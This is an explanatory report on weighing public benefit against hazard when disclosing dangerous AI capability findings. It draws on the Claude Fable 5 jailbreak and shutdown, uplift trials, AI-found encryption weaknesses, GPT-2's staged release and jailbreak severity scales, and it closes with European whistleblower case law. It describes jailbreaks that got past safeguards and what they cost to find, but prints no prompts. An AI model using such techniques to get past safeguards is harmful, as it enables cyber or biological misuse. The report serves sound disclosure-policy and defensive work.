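# Weighing Public Interest Against Hazard When Disclosing Dangerous AI Capability Findings

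## What there is to disclose, and why the choice is hard

Companies, universities, governments and amateurs test AI models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working with dangerous pathogens. Some of these tests produce a finding (a result showing that a model has a dangerous capability, or that people can make it use one). The finder (the person or group who obtained the result) must then decide whether to publish, whom to tell first and how much detail to give. This is hard because a report that helps the developer (the company or laboratory that built the model) fix a weakness can also help someone else exploit it.

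Dual-use research is work whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a broader idea, the information hazard, which is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. One kind is the attention hazard, the risk that publicity points people to a danger they would not have pursued, even if every fact was already public. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and research groups, asks to what extent people who want to do harm lack ideas and to what extent they lack resources. If they mostly lack ideas, even a vague announcement can add to the risk of harm, but if they lack skill and materials, the risk comes mainly from publishing the details.

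### Four kinds of finding

The most familiar finding is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and access limits that developers use to stop a model from giving dangerous help. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with its heaviest safeguards yet against hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what followed. Researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same tasks and concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked nothing new. The US government took the matter more seriously and put export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the model off for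 everyone until July 1. The two sides had no common scale for judging how serious the jailbreak was. The jailbreak was narrow, whereas a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the end of June.

A finding can also be a measurement, such as how much better people do a dangerous task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. Researchers call this uplift, and they usually measure it by giving one group the model and another group only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model a virology workflow. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it, though the AI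 group tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

Deciding whether to publish a figure like that is harder than it may seem. The figure contains no recipe and looks reassuring, but it holds for only one setting and one generation of models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biology problems that people solve at a computer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the mid-2025 models had frequently given participants wrong advice. Models from 2026 give better advice, so the trial's result is a poor guide to what novices could do now.

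A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or assist with, something that could cause severe harm, and it often needs human participants only for comparison. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a set of biology tasks for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work on their own. Its makers recruited biologists with doctorates or equivalent industry experience, gave them up to five hours per task without AI help, and ran each model ten times on each task. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that every agent tested beat the median expert on three kinds of task. Some models refused many of the questions, so the benchmark's makers corrected the scores for refusals. The corrected scores are closer to what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Publishing such a score reveals little that someone could misuse, but publishing the questions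 and worked answers could reveal more.

When an AI makes a hazardous discovery, the discovery itself is the danger. On December 2, 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithm. A developer can change a filter after a jailbreak, but no change to its model will repair encryption that banks and phone makers have already installed.

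### Who the finders are

An independent researcher usually sees only what any customer sees. She has accepted the developer's terms of service, may have signed no other agreement, and risks losing her account or receiving a legal threat. For Fable 5, she can at least report jailbreaks to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform companies use to collect reports of security flaws.

Contracted evaluators see more, sometimes before a model is released. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) measured the uplift from an unreleased model against internet access, dividing 527 red teams (testers who play attackers) among three experimental conditions. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a 157-person trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Contracts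 for such work commonly limit what an evaluator may publish. An evaluator who breaks one can be sued and, perhaps more importantly, lose access to the next model.

A developer's employees may know of models and test results that no outsider has heard of. They normally sign a confidentiality clause, so an employee who gives even a careful and accurate warning can be fired and sued for damages.

Government testers can examine several companies' models and may also see intelligence that the companies lack, but they can go to prison for breaking the secrecy laws that bind them. The day after the American warning about encryption, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not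 name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. His agency had learned of it through classified channels.

Real finders do not always fit these types. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, and it could reach senior officials by phone in an evening. A hobbyist with the same jailbreak would hardly have had the same effect.

### Whom to tell, when, and in what detail

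Someone who finds a dangerous AI capability has to decide separately whom to tell, when to tell them, and in what detail, though people often argue about disclosure as if the only options were to publish everything or stay silent. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that for AI research in general, changing what researchers share, with whom and when will change how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

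The choice of recipient matters because a developer can adjust its safeguards, while a government can take a model off the market. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on a Thursday night, at least five other companies also called, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. on Friday. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials had given the company 90 minutes to withdraw its models, without any details of the threat. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the response was far out of proportion to the findings. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem when it could have fixed it or paused access.

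Sometimes a finder has no obvious person to tell. Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, where the weakness lies in human eyesight, so no company is responsible for fixing it. A finder who looks for people who can help must also reveal that the danger exists, which creates an attention hazard.

Partnership on AI lists several alternatives to immediate release. A finder can wait until protections are ready, release the work in stages, wait for some event (such as another group nearing the same result), or set a date in advance to publish or reconsider. A finder can also limit the detail disclosed, by publishing an insight without the trained model that embodies it or by giving the full material only to people who ask and pass a check.

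Two cryptography cases from late 2026 show how differently the answers can combine. On November 16 Anthropic gave a group of outside experts its results on lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and two weeks later it published them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why that was tolerable: against the current US standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. The discoveries the NSA announced two days later concern encryption in use, and the public warning left out the details. This protected them but made the warning less clear. For a day nobody outside could tell whether it referred to Anthropic's paper, until Whitehouse said that it did not.

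### GPT-2 and "responsible disclosure"

Much of AI's vocabulary for these choices came from computer security. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* describes the debate before 2019, when several experts suggested that computer scientists might adopt responsible disclosure, in which security researchers generally warn a software maker about a flaw before announcing it. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, thought it might be right to suppress a harmful finding that was hard to discover but easy to reproduce.

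On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the uses the company feared, including misleading news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a paper and a much smaller model as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In May it released a larger version and shared the two largest with selected partners. OpenAI staged the releases to leave time between them for analyzing risks and benefits, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019). It released the full model in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and a survey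 by its partners at Cornell had found that readers rated the full model's text barely more credible than text from the next size down, at 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10.

Critics had objected before November. EFF, the digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks when it owed the public a rigorous assessment, and wanted academics to have the full model. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and released it to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

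Shevlane and Dafoe's own objection is more fundamental, because it applies to the critics as well. Both sides had borrowed from a field in which a software maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. GPT-2's power to deceive rested on people's trust in fluent writing, which nobody can patch, and OpenAI, as both finder and developer, had no one to notify who could fix it. The delay gave people time to study and argue. It is hard to say whether it prevented any harm, since one would expect nine quiet months whether the staging worked or the model was never very dangerous. Staging can also fail outright. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the image generator Stable Diffusion began with a hosted version in 2022, and that its weights, the files that let anyone run it, leaked 12 days later.

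The security analogy fits some cases better now than it did in 2019. Many leading models run on their developers' own servers behind safeguards the developers can change, so when someone finds a jailbreak, a developer is responsible for it and may be able to fix it. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it says this blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, a drawback most software patches don't have. Since 2019, researchers have also run trials to measure dangers that OpenAI could only list, and governments have begun to act on findings, sometimes within a day. Uplift results and discoveries about encryption still raise the GPT-2 problem, because no single company can issue the fix.

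### Three older traditions

People in other fields have worked on parts of this decision for decades. The European Court of Human Rights weighs six factors, known as the Guja criteria, to decide when a worker may break a duty of confidence in the public interest. These criteria are more useful to an AI company's employee than to a hobbyist who has no such duty. Security researchers mostly expect a flaw to become public eventually and argue about when. They usually favor coordinated disclosure, in which the people who can fix the flaw hear about it first and everyone else hears after a fix or a deadline. Life scientists have had to ask whether to publish at all, and in what detail, most famously in the dispute over papers on H5N1 bird flu. They can rarely count on a fix because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, some viruses are very hard to make a vaccine against.

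## Estimating the harm and the benefit a disclosure would add

A finder deciding whether to publish should count only the harm and benefit that publication would add. If attackers already have a method, publishing it gives them little, however dangerous the method is. Likewise, if a developer would fix a weakness after a private email, the fix is no reason to tell the public as well. What an attacker could learn or do without the disclosure is called the counterfactual baseline, and many arguments about whether a finding is dangerous are really about that baseline.

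### A worked example

The harm that publication adds is a product:

added harm = (chance that attackers have the method if the finder publishes − chance that they have it if she does not) × chance that having it leads to a successful attack × loss from the attack

Suppose someone finds a jailbreak. She estimates a 90% chance that attackers will have the method if she publishes and a 20% chance if she stays silent. She guesses that having it leads to a successful attack 1% of the time, and that the attack would do 1,000 units of harm, on whatever scale she chooses. The added harm from publishing is (0.9 − 0.2) × 0.01 × 1,000, or 7. If the public would gain 3 on the same scale from reading about the jailbreak, she should not publish yet, because the added harm is greater than the benefit.

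Now suppose she tells the developer first, and the developer's fix blocks 95% of the attacks that would have worked. The added harm falls to 0.35, and she should publish. Or suppose there is no fix, but people on a forum are already trading something similar, so attackers are 80% likely to have the method without her help. The added harm from publishing the same jailbreak is then (0.9 − 0.8) × 0.01 × 1,000, or 1, and again she should publish.

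The figure of 3 does not include the value of a private report. Even if the finder never publishes, a 20% chance that attackers find the method themselves means an expected harm of 2, and the fix removes 1.9 of it. At 80%, the expected harm is 8 and the fix removes 7.6. So a finder who learns that her jailbreak is already circulating has less reason to keep quiet and much more reason to report it to the developer quickly.

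A single average can also hide differences between attackers. Suppose skilled attackers are 85% likely to have a jailbreak method already and 95% likely after publication, and those with a method succeed 5% of the time. Publication then adds 5 successes per 1,000 skilled attackers. For novices, publication raises the chance of having a method from 5% to 90%, but if only one in a thousand of those with a method succeeds, it adds just 0.85 successes per 1,000 novices. If the jailbroken model does the expert's part of the work and novices with a method succeed 2% of the time, that figure rises to 17.

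### Rare and very large losses

The finder has some evidence about who has her method, but almost none about the worst thing anyone could do with it. Suppose a small share of successful attacks are catastrophic and each cause harm of 10 million instead of 1,000. The table shows the added harm for different guesses about that share.

| Case | No catastrophes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
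| Publish at once | 7 | 14 | 77 |
| Publish after the fix | 0.35 | 0.7 | 3.85 |
| No fix, method 80% likely to be known | 1 | 2 | 11 |

Against a benefit of 3, a share of one in 10,000 changes none of the verdicts, while a share of one in 1,000 makes publication look wrong in every row, including after the fix. Nobody has data to show which guess is more accurate for a kind of attack that has never happened. Someone who distrusts publication can therefore always justify withholding by imagining a worse catastrophe, and someone who favors publication can dismiss the catastrophe as speculation.

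The arithmetic is still useful in two ways. First, a finder can calculate the break-even chance of a successful attack. In the original case, publishing at once is right only if that chance is below about 0.43% (3 ÷ (0.7 × 1,000)). An expert who won't name a probability may still be willing to say whether it is above or below that figure. Second, the finder can compare ways of publishing, because the unknown loss from an attack is the same for each and cancels out. Waiting for the fix cuts the added harm twentyfold whether the loss from an attack is 1,000 or 10 million. The loss doesn't cancel if the options reach different attackers. For example, cutting the technical detail from a report may stop novices but not experts, who may do more damage.

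### Finding the baseline

The chance that attackers would have the method anyway is easier to study than the size of a catastrophe, but researchers disagree about which baseline to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body that leading AI developers set up, calls the choice of baseline an open question. Uplift trials usually compare a new model with the internet alone, which makes the model look more dangerous than a comparison with last year's models would.

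Anthropic's tests of the Amazon jailbreak against weaker models provide direct evidence, which most findings lack, of what attackers could do without the disclosure. Every other model Anthropic tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. Such tests can overstate what attackers could already do, though, if the tester points the weaker model to a known flaw that an attacker starting from nothing would first have to find.

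For a jailbreak, the baseline also includes every other jailbreak. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Since another jailbreak always exists, the estimate depends on how much effort it takes to find. A skilled team can sometimes find one quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

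For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Finding one cost $58 for the weakest model and an estimated $14,000 or more for the strongest. An attacker who could use any of the four can choose the weakest, so publishing a jailbreak for the strongest adds much less than $14,000 worth of help, unless that model can do something dangerous that the weakest cannot.

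The drawback of comparing each finding with what is already available is that the baseline keeps rising. If five findings in a row each raise attackers' success by 10% over what the previous one made possible, no single disclosure looks alarming, but together they raise success by 61%. A finder can guard against this by also comparing her result with what was available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier.

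### What the public gains

The most obvious benefit of a disclosure is that the developer can fix the flaw. Only the developer needs the full method to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, so a private report will often be enough. One can measure a fix by how many days it takes, what share of attempts it stops and how many harmless requests it blocks. A fix counts as a benefit of publication only if the developer would otherwise have been slower or done nothing.

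Disclosure lets other people prepare. If a hospital's security team learns that a certain kind of attack has become easier, it can install updates sooner, and it doesn't need the prompt that made the attack easier. CNAS makes a similar point about governments, which could help secure the systems that attackers are likely to target once a jailbreak makes cyberattacks possible for more people. One could measure this benefit by counting the organizations that acted on a warning and the attacks they then stopped. The count will be rough, because an attack that fails early often leaves no record.

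Disclosure lets other scientists check the claim. The value of a check is the chance that it changes a decision multiplied by the harm of the mistake it prevents. If an alarming result has a 30% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong result would do 10 units of harm, a decisive check is worth 3 units. That harm can be large, since acting on a finding can mean withdrawing a model from everyone, as with Fable 5. Whoever repeats the experiment needs the operational detail, but a few trusted teams may be enough. Everyone else can judge much of the work from the number of attempts, the comparison group and the scoring rules, which the finder can usually publish without the prompts.

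Users and regulators can also hold the developer to account, which requires the least detail of all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that policymakers and users should be told that jailbreaks exist. A notice could name the model, the kind of harm, and the dates on which the developer received the report and fixed the problem. FAR.AI's prices similarly let customers compare safeguards without learning how to defeat them. Analysts can observe whether customers switch or developers fix problems faster after such notices, but it is hard to express the result in the same unit as a loss from an attack. People therefore tend to leave accountability out of their estimates, which amounts to valuing it at zero.

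Much of the benefit of disclosure doesn't depend on publishing the method. In the worked example, suppose a bare notice would bring 2.5 of the total benefit of 3 and add almost no harm. Publishing the method as well would add the remaining 0.5 of benefit. After a fix, that is worth doing, because it adds only 0.35 of harm. In the case where attackers were already 80% likely to have the method, publishing it adds 1 of harm, so the finder should publish only the notice. If she had compared full publication only with silence, she would have wrongly chosen to publish the method.

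### Kinds of information hazard

Bostrom's typology of information hazards helps explain how even a bare notice can do harm. It sorts hazards partly by the way information travels. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. Bostrom also listed attention hazards, template hazards, where people imitate an example, and evocation hazards, where a vivid presentation stirs up harmful states of mind that a dry one would not. In a signaling hazard, people's actions reveal something about them that they did not state.

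Silence can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A careful observer may draw a similar inference when a developer abruptly withdraws a model, or when an agency warns of a threat but refuses to name it.

Some evidence suggests that attention hazards are real. Ayman al-Zawahiri, a future leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. *Wall Street Journal* reporters later recovered the memo from a computer in Kabul. Al-Qaeda started a program but never built such a weapon. One memo is weak evidence, but it fits the view that publicity can motivate a group to seek a weapon without giving it the skill to build one.

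Bostrom also sorted information hazards by their effects. The most relevant type here is the enemy hazard, in which information makes an adversary stronger. Others can be as mild as spoiling the end of a film. Calling something an information hazard therefore does little to help decide whether to publish it, because the label applies regardless of the size of the harm or the benefit.

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish proposed a narrower scheme for biotechnology in *Bioinfohazards* (2019). They distinguish ideas from implementation details, and malicious actors from careless ones, which gives four combinations. A malicious actor may get a new idea, or get the details he was missing for an idea he already had. A careless actor, such as a researcher who repeats a risky experiment without proper containment, can cause accidental harm with either. In terms of the worked example, ideas mainly raise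 the number of people who try something, and details raise the chance that they succeed.

In AI cases, people usually picture a terrorist or a criminal gang and can easily forget careless actors. Someone who copies a published jailbreak out of curiosity and gives the unlocked model access to a real network could cause damage by accident. Deterrence and criminal law do little to stop people who do not expect to hurt anyone.

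Crawford, Adamson and Ladish also list hazards that a finder could miss by looking only at the present. Harmless information can become dangerous after a later advance. This matters a great deal for AI, because novices who cannot follow a protocol today may be able to once a better model can coach them. A badly made warning can also make people less willing to believe the next one. Their list also includes the risks of secrecy, such as the chance that nobody stops dangerous work because too few people know about it.

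### Attackers, defenders and the offense–defense balance

The typologies sort hazards without weighing them against anything. Shevlane and Dafoe try to weigh them by asking whether publishing research helps those who would misuse it more than those who would prevent the misuse. They break the answer into five factors.

One factor in estimating the harm a disclosure would add is counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or from each other. This is often likely in software, because attackers search the same programs as everyone else. Far fewer people could independently repeat an advanced virology experiment.

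Attackers must also be able to understand and apply what they read. By this measure, disclosure is riskier in software than in biology, because anyone can copy and run a finished exploit, while a virology paper is of little use to someone without a laboratory and the skills to work in it.

The remaining factors concern defense: how many more people will work on a solution after the disclosure, whether an effective solution exists, and how difficult and costly it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it. A software patch is usually quick to write and send out, whereas a new vaccine may take years to develop, and health services must then manufacture it, distribute it and persuade people to take it. These differences are the main reason openness favors defenders in software. Anthropic relies on the same argument when it lets its models find simple vulnerabilities, and it cites the US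 government's position that responsible disclosure of a new vulnerability is in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases".

AI findings differ on these factors. A fix to a model on the developer's own servers reaches every user at once, which makes it easier to deploy than a software patch, but it may stop only one technique and leave the underlying weakness. If the developer has released the model's weights, it cannot fix the copies people already have.

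Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only misuse, so scientific checking and accountability count only to the extent that they reduce it. The framework also assigns no weights to its five factors. Someone who finds a jailbreak that is easy to use and easy to fix can see which considerations conflict, but must still decide which is stronger.

The balance between attackers and defenders in a field may also change. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), modeled cyberattacks that exploit software flaws and found that growing investment by both sides favors attackers while investment is low, and defenders once it is high enough. If AI makes flaws easy to find, attackers could gain most at first, until defenders have found and fixed nearly all of them. Attackers can also work out how to exploit a flaw by studying its patch, which Anthropic gives as a reason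 for blocking Fable 5 from writing exploits automatically. As this work gets faster, defenders have less time to install the patch, and the old case for openness in software depended on their having that time.

The framework also needs evidence that is often missing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which covers models that anyone can download, found that existing research was insufficient to establish how much these models add to the risk from technology people already have. Where nobody has measured counterfactual possession, people can use the framework to organize an argument about disclosure but not to settle it.

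### Scales for the severity of a jailbreak

In July 2026, after the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CJS has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

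The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. It gets the top score of 4 if the output matches the work of a domain expert or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. If only some of the output works and it takes an expert to tell which, the score drops. Breadth is the number of distinct targets or kinds of attack that the same technique works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks for discoverability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

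A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. For any other jailbreak, assessors may raise the provisional level but may not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, because no fix is possible soon, because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, or because it has already produced a critical vulnerability in widely used software.

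Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a very common piece of logging software, to show why the baseline matters. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If a jailbroken model produced the same output today, the score would be zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

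This matches the rule of counting only what changes, but it means a jailbreak's score can fall because a rival has released a capable model with poor safeguards, even though nobody is any safer. The scale also adds its scores, whereas the expected-harm calculation multiplies its terms. High scores for breadth and discoverability can therefore make up for a slight capability gain, as long as the gain is above zero.

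A jailbreak's discoverability depends partly on whether the finder publishes it, so she cannot decide whether to publish from a single CJS level. She would need to score the jailbreak twice, once as a secret and once as public knowledge, and compare the scores.

CNAS had proposed four axes of its own on June 26, four days before Anthropic outlined its criteria.

| Question | Anthropic's CJS | CNAS |
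|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the model gives? | Capability gain over existing tools | Unlocks: how harmful the content is, and whether people could get it elsewhere |
| How widely does the jailbreak work? | Breadth, within cyber tasks | Universality: one prompt, many in one domain, or many across domains |
| How much work is left for the attacker? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
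| How long does the jailbreak hold? | No separate axis | Depth: one reply, a conversation, or long work as an agent |
| Who can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion: from one expert team to anyone who can copy a public prompt |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that lasts through hours of independent work by an AI agent can do things that a single forbidden answer cannot. CNAS's universality axis also covers biology and chemistry, which CJS leaves out. However, CNAS gives no points or total, so two assessors could agree on every axis and still disagree about the overall severity. It proposes that two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA, run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity and authorize public disclosure.

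Either set of axes would have helped identify the point of disagreement about the Amazon jailbreak. By Anthropic's own test results, the jailbreak's capability gain was zero or close to it. An official who thought the jailbreak was serious would have had to dispute the comparison with other models or argue that something outside the axes justified a higher level.

Both scales measure how bad it would be for attackers to have a jailbreak, but neither measures the benefit of disclosing it. A high score is a reason to respond quickly, but not necessarily a reason for secrecy. CJS assessors may raise a jailbreak's level because no fix is coming soon, which is also when likely victims would benefit most from a warning. A finder who used the level to decide how secret to be would therefore keep quiet in some of these cases.

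Anthropic's four axes also leave out where the model is running and whether anyone is exploiting the jailbreak, although Anthropic does mention active attacks on power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, says the same jailbreak poses a completely different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can act on a company's live systems. According to the newsletter, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set federal agencies' deadlines for fixing flaws and now uses a decision procedure that takes such context into account.

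It also matters who does the scoring, because a low score can spare a developer an emergency fix and perhaps further government intervention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies contest the severity of jailbreaks and decide alone how long to take over a fix. The rule that discretion can only raise a CJS level gives limited protection, because most of the judgment goes into the axis scores, before the floor is set. A developer that compares against a broad set of "existing tools" can reduce the capability gain to zero and end the assessment there.

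*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating in November 2026 that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The rating would give the industry a common scale, but the Forum's members build the models. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale will lack credibility if the companies it rates also own it, and would prefer that it belong to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. OWASP is developing an AI scoring system, and the newsletter's author discloses that he is one of its founding members.

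Finders also have an interest in higher scores, which can bring a larger bounty or more attention, and some finders work for the developer's competitors. Whoever assigns a score could partly address this by publishing the score on each axis and the list of tools and models used as the baseline. Outsiders could then repeat the comparison and contest it, and the list would not help an attacker.

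## The European human rights test for leaking confidential information

A finder who concludes that a disclosure would do more good than harm may still owe her employer confidentiality, and a court may have to decide whether the public interest overrides that duty. In the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, that decision depends partly on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has violated the article, usually after the applicant has lost in the national courts.

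### Article 10 and its general test

The first paragraph of Article 10 gives everyone the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas" without interference by public authorities. Under the second paragraph, states may restrict this freedom for certain purposes, including to protect national security, public safety, and the reputation and rights of others, and to prevent people from disclosing information they received in confidence.

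A punishment for speech violates Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights unless it meets three conditions. The European Court of Human Rights applied them to the dismissal of a civil servant in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). First, the law must provide for the punishment clearly enough for people to foresee it. Second, the punishment must serve one of the purposes listed in Article 10. Third, it must be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it answers a "pressing social need", is proportionate to its purpose and rests on relevant and sufficient reasons. National authorities have some latitude in judging necessity, known as the margin of appreciation, but the Court reviews how they use it.

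Disputes about leaks usually depend on whether the state's response was necessary. Iacob Guja, the civil servant, gave up his argument that the rules he had broken were too vague, and the Court accepted that his dismissal served to protect confidential information. It still had to decide whether Moldova had needed to dismiss him.

### Guja v. Moldova

Guja headed the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. According to the European Court of Human Rights, four police officers under investigation for ill-treating detainees wrote to senior politicians in 2002 to ask for protection. Vadim Mişin, the deputy speaker of parliament, forwarded their letter to the Prosecutor General and asked in a note whether the Deputy Prosecutor General was fighting crime or the police. Prosecutors later dropped the case against the officers. In January 2003 Moldova's president publicly urged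 law enforcement officers to ignore pressure from officials, and a few days later Guja sent Mişin's note and a letter from a deputy interior minister to a newspaper. His employer dismissed him in March, and the Moldovan courts refused to reinstate him.

The Strasbourg Court unanimously found a violation. Moldova had no procedure for reporting wrongdoing at work, and the Prosecutor General had known of the note for about six months and had shown no sign of acting on it. Both letters were genuine, and the Court saw no reason to think that Guja had acted for personal gain. The articles may have damaged public trust in the prosecutors' independence, but the Court thought it more important for the public to know about political pressure on prosecutors. Dismissal was also the heaviest penalty available. The Court awarded Guja €10,000 in damages.

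The judges considered six matters, which became the Guja criteria: the channel Guja used, the authenticity of the letters, his good faith, the public interest, the damage and the severity of the punishment. The European Court of Human Rights restated and refined them in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), a case about an employee of the accounting firm PwC who gave clients' tax returns to a journalist. Judges examine each criterion separately, in no fixed order and without ranking them, and then decide the case by considering them all together.

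### Channel, authenticity and good faith

An employee should normally go to a superior or another competent authority before she goes to the public. The Court has rejected claims from people who knew of an internal channel and could not convincingly explain why they had not used it. But an employee may go outside the organization at once if the internal channel does not exist or does not work reliably, if she is likely to face retaliation, or if her information concerns the very essence of the employer's business.

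In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered the dismissal of Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse in a Berlin home for the elderly. For almost two years, she and her colleagues had repeatedly told managers that they had too few staff to care for patients properly. In November 2004 her lawyer gave the company two weeks to explain what it would do. The company rejected her accusations, and in December he filed a criminal complaint for fraud, arguing that it was charging for care it did not provide. Prosecutors dropped the complaint. The company learned from a leaflet that the complaint had been filed and dismissed her without notice. A Berlin appeal court upheld the dismissal, partly because she had never asked her employer to look into the specific allegation of fraud. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation and held that Germany had not shown that another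 internal complaint would have worked.

The duty to report internally matters much less if the employer's conduct is legal. PwC was preparing lawful tax returns, so Raphaël Halet had no wrongdoing to report to his superiors. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that when workers object to their employer's normal and lawful business, only an outside channel is likely to be effective, and that this channel may be the media.

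Authenticity covers whether the allegations are accurate as well as whether any documents are genuine. A leaker must check her information carefully, as far as circumstances permit. If she did so, she does not lose protection merely because an investigation later proves her wrong.

Lothar Gawlik lost his case at the European Court of Human Rights, *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), because he had not adequately checked his suspicion before reporting it. He was deputy chief physician of the country's only public hospital. On September 9, 2014, he saw in the electronic files that four patients had died after receiving morphine, and he concluded that his superior had practiced active euthanasia. He told the head of a parliamentary committee that day and filed a criminal complaint two days later. Gawlik knew that the electronic files were incomplete, and he could have read the full paper files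 at any time. Two outside experts who studied the paper files found that the patients had needed the morphine and had not died of it. The hospital dismissed him without notice, and the court found no violation of his right to freedom of expression.

Gawlik had said the matter was urgent, and if he had been right, patients could have died while he waited. But the Liechtenstein courts found that he would have seen immediately from the paper files that his suspicion was unfounded. An accusation of killing patients can also ruin an innocent colleague. The case suggests that a leaker can skip a long inquiry when the matter is urgent, but must still make any quick check she can.

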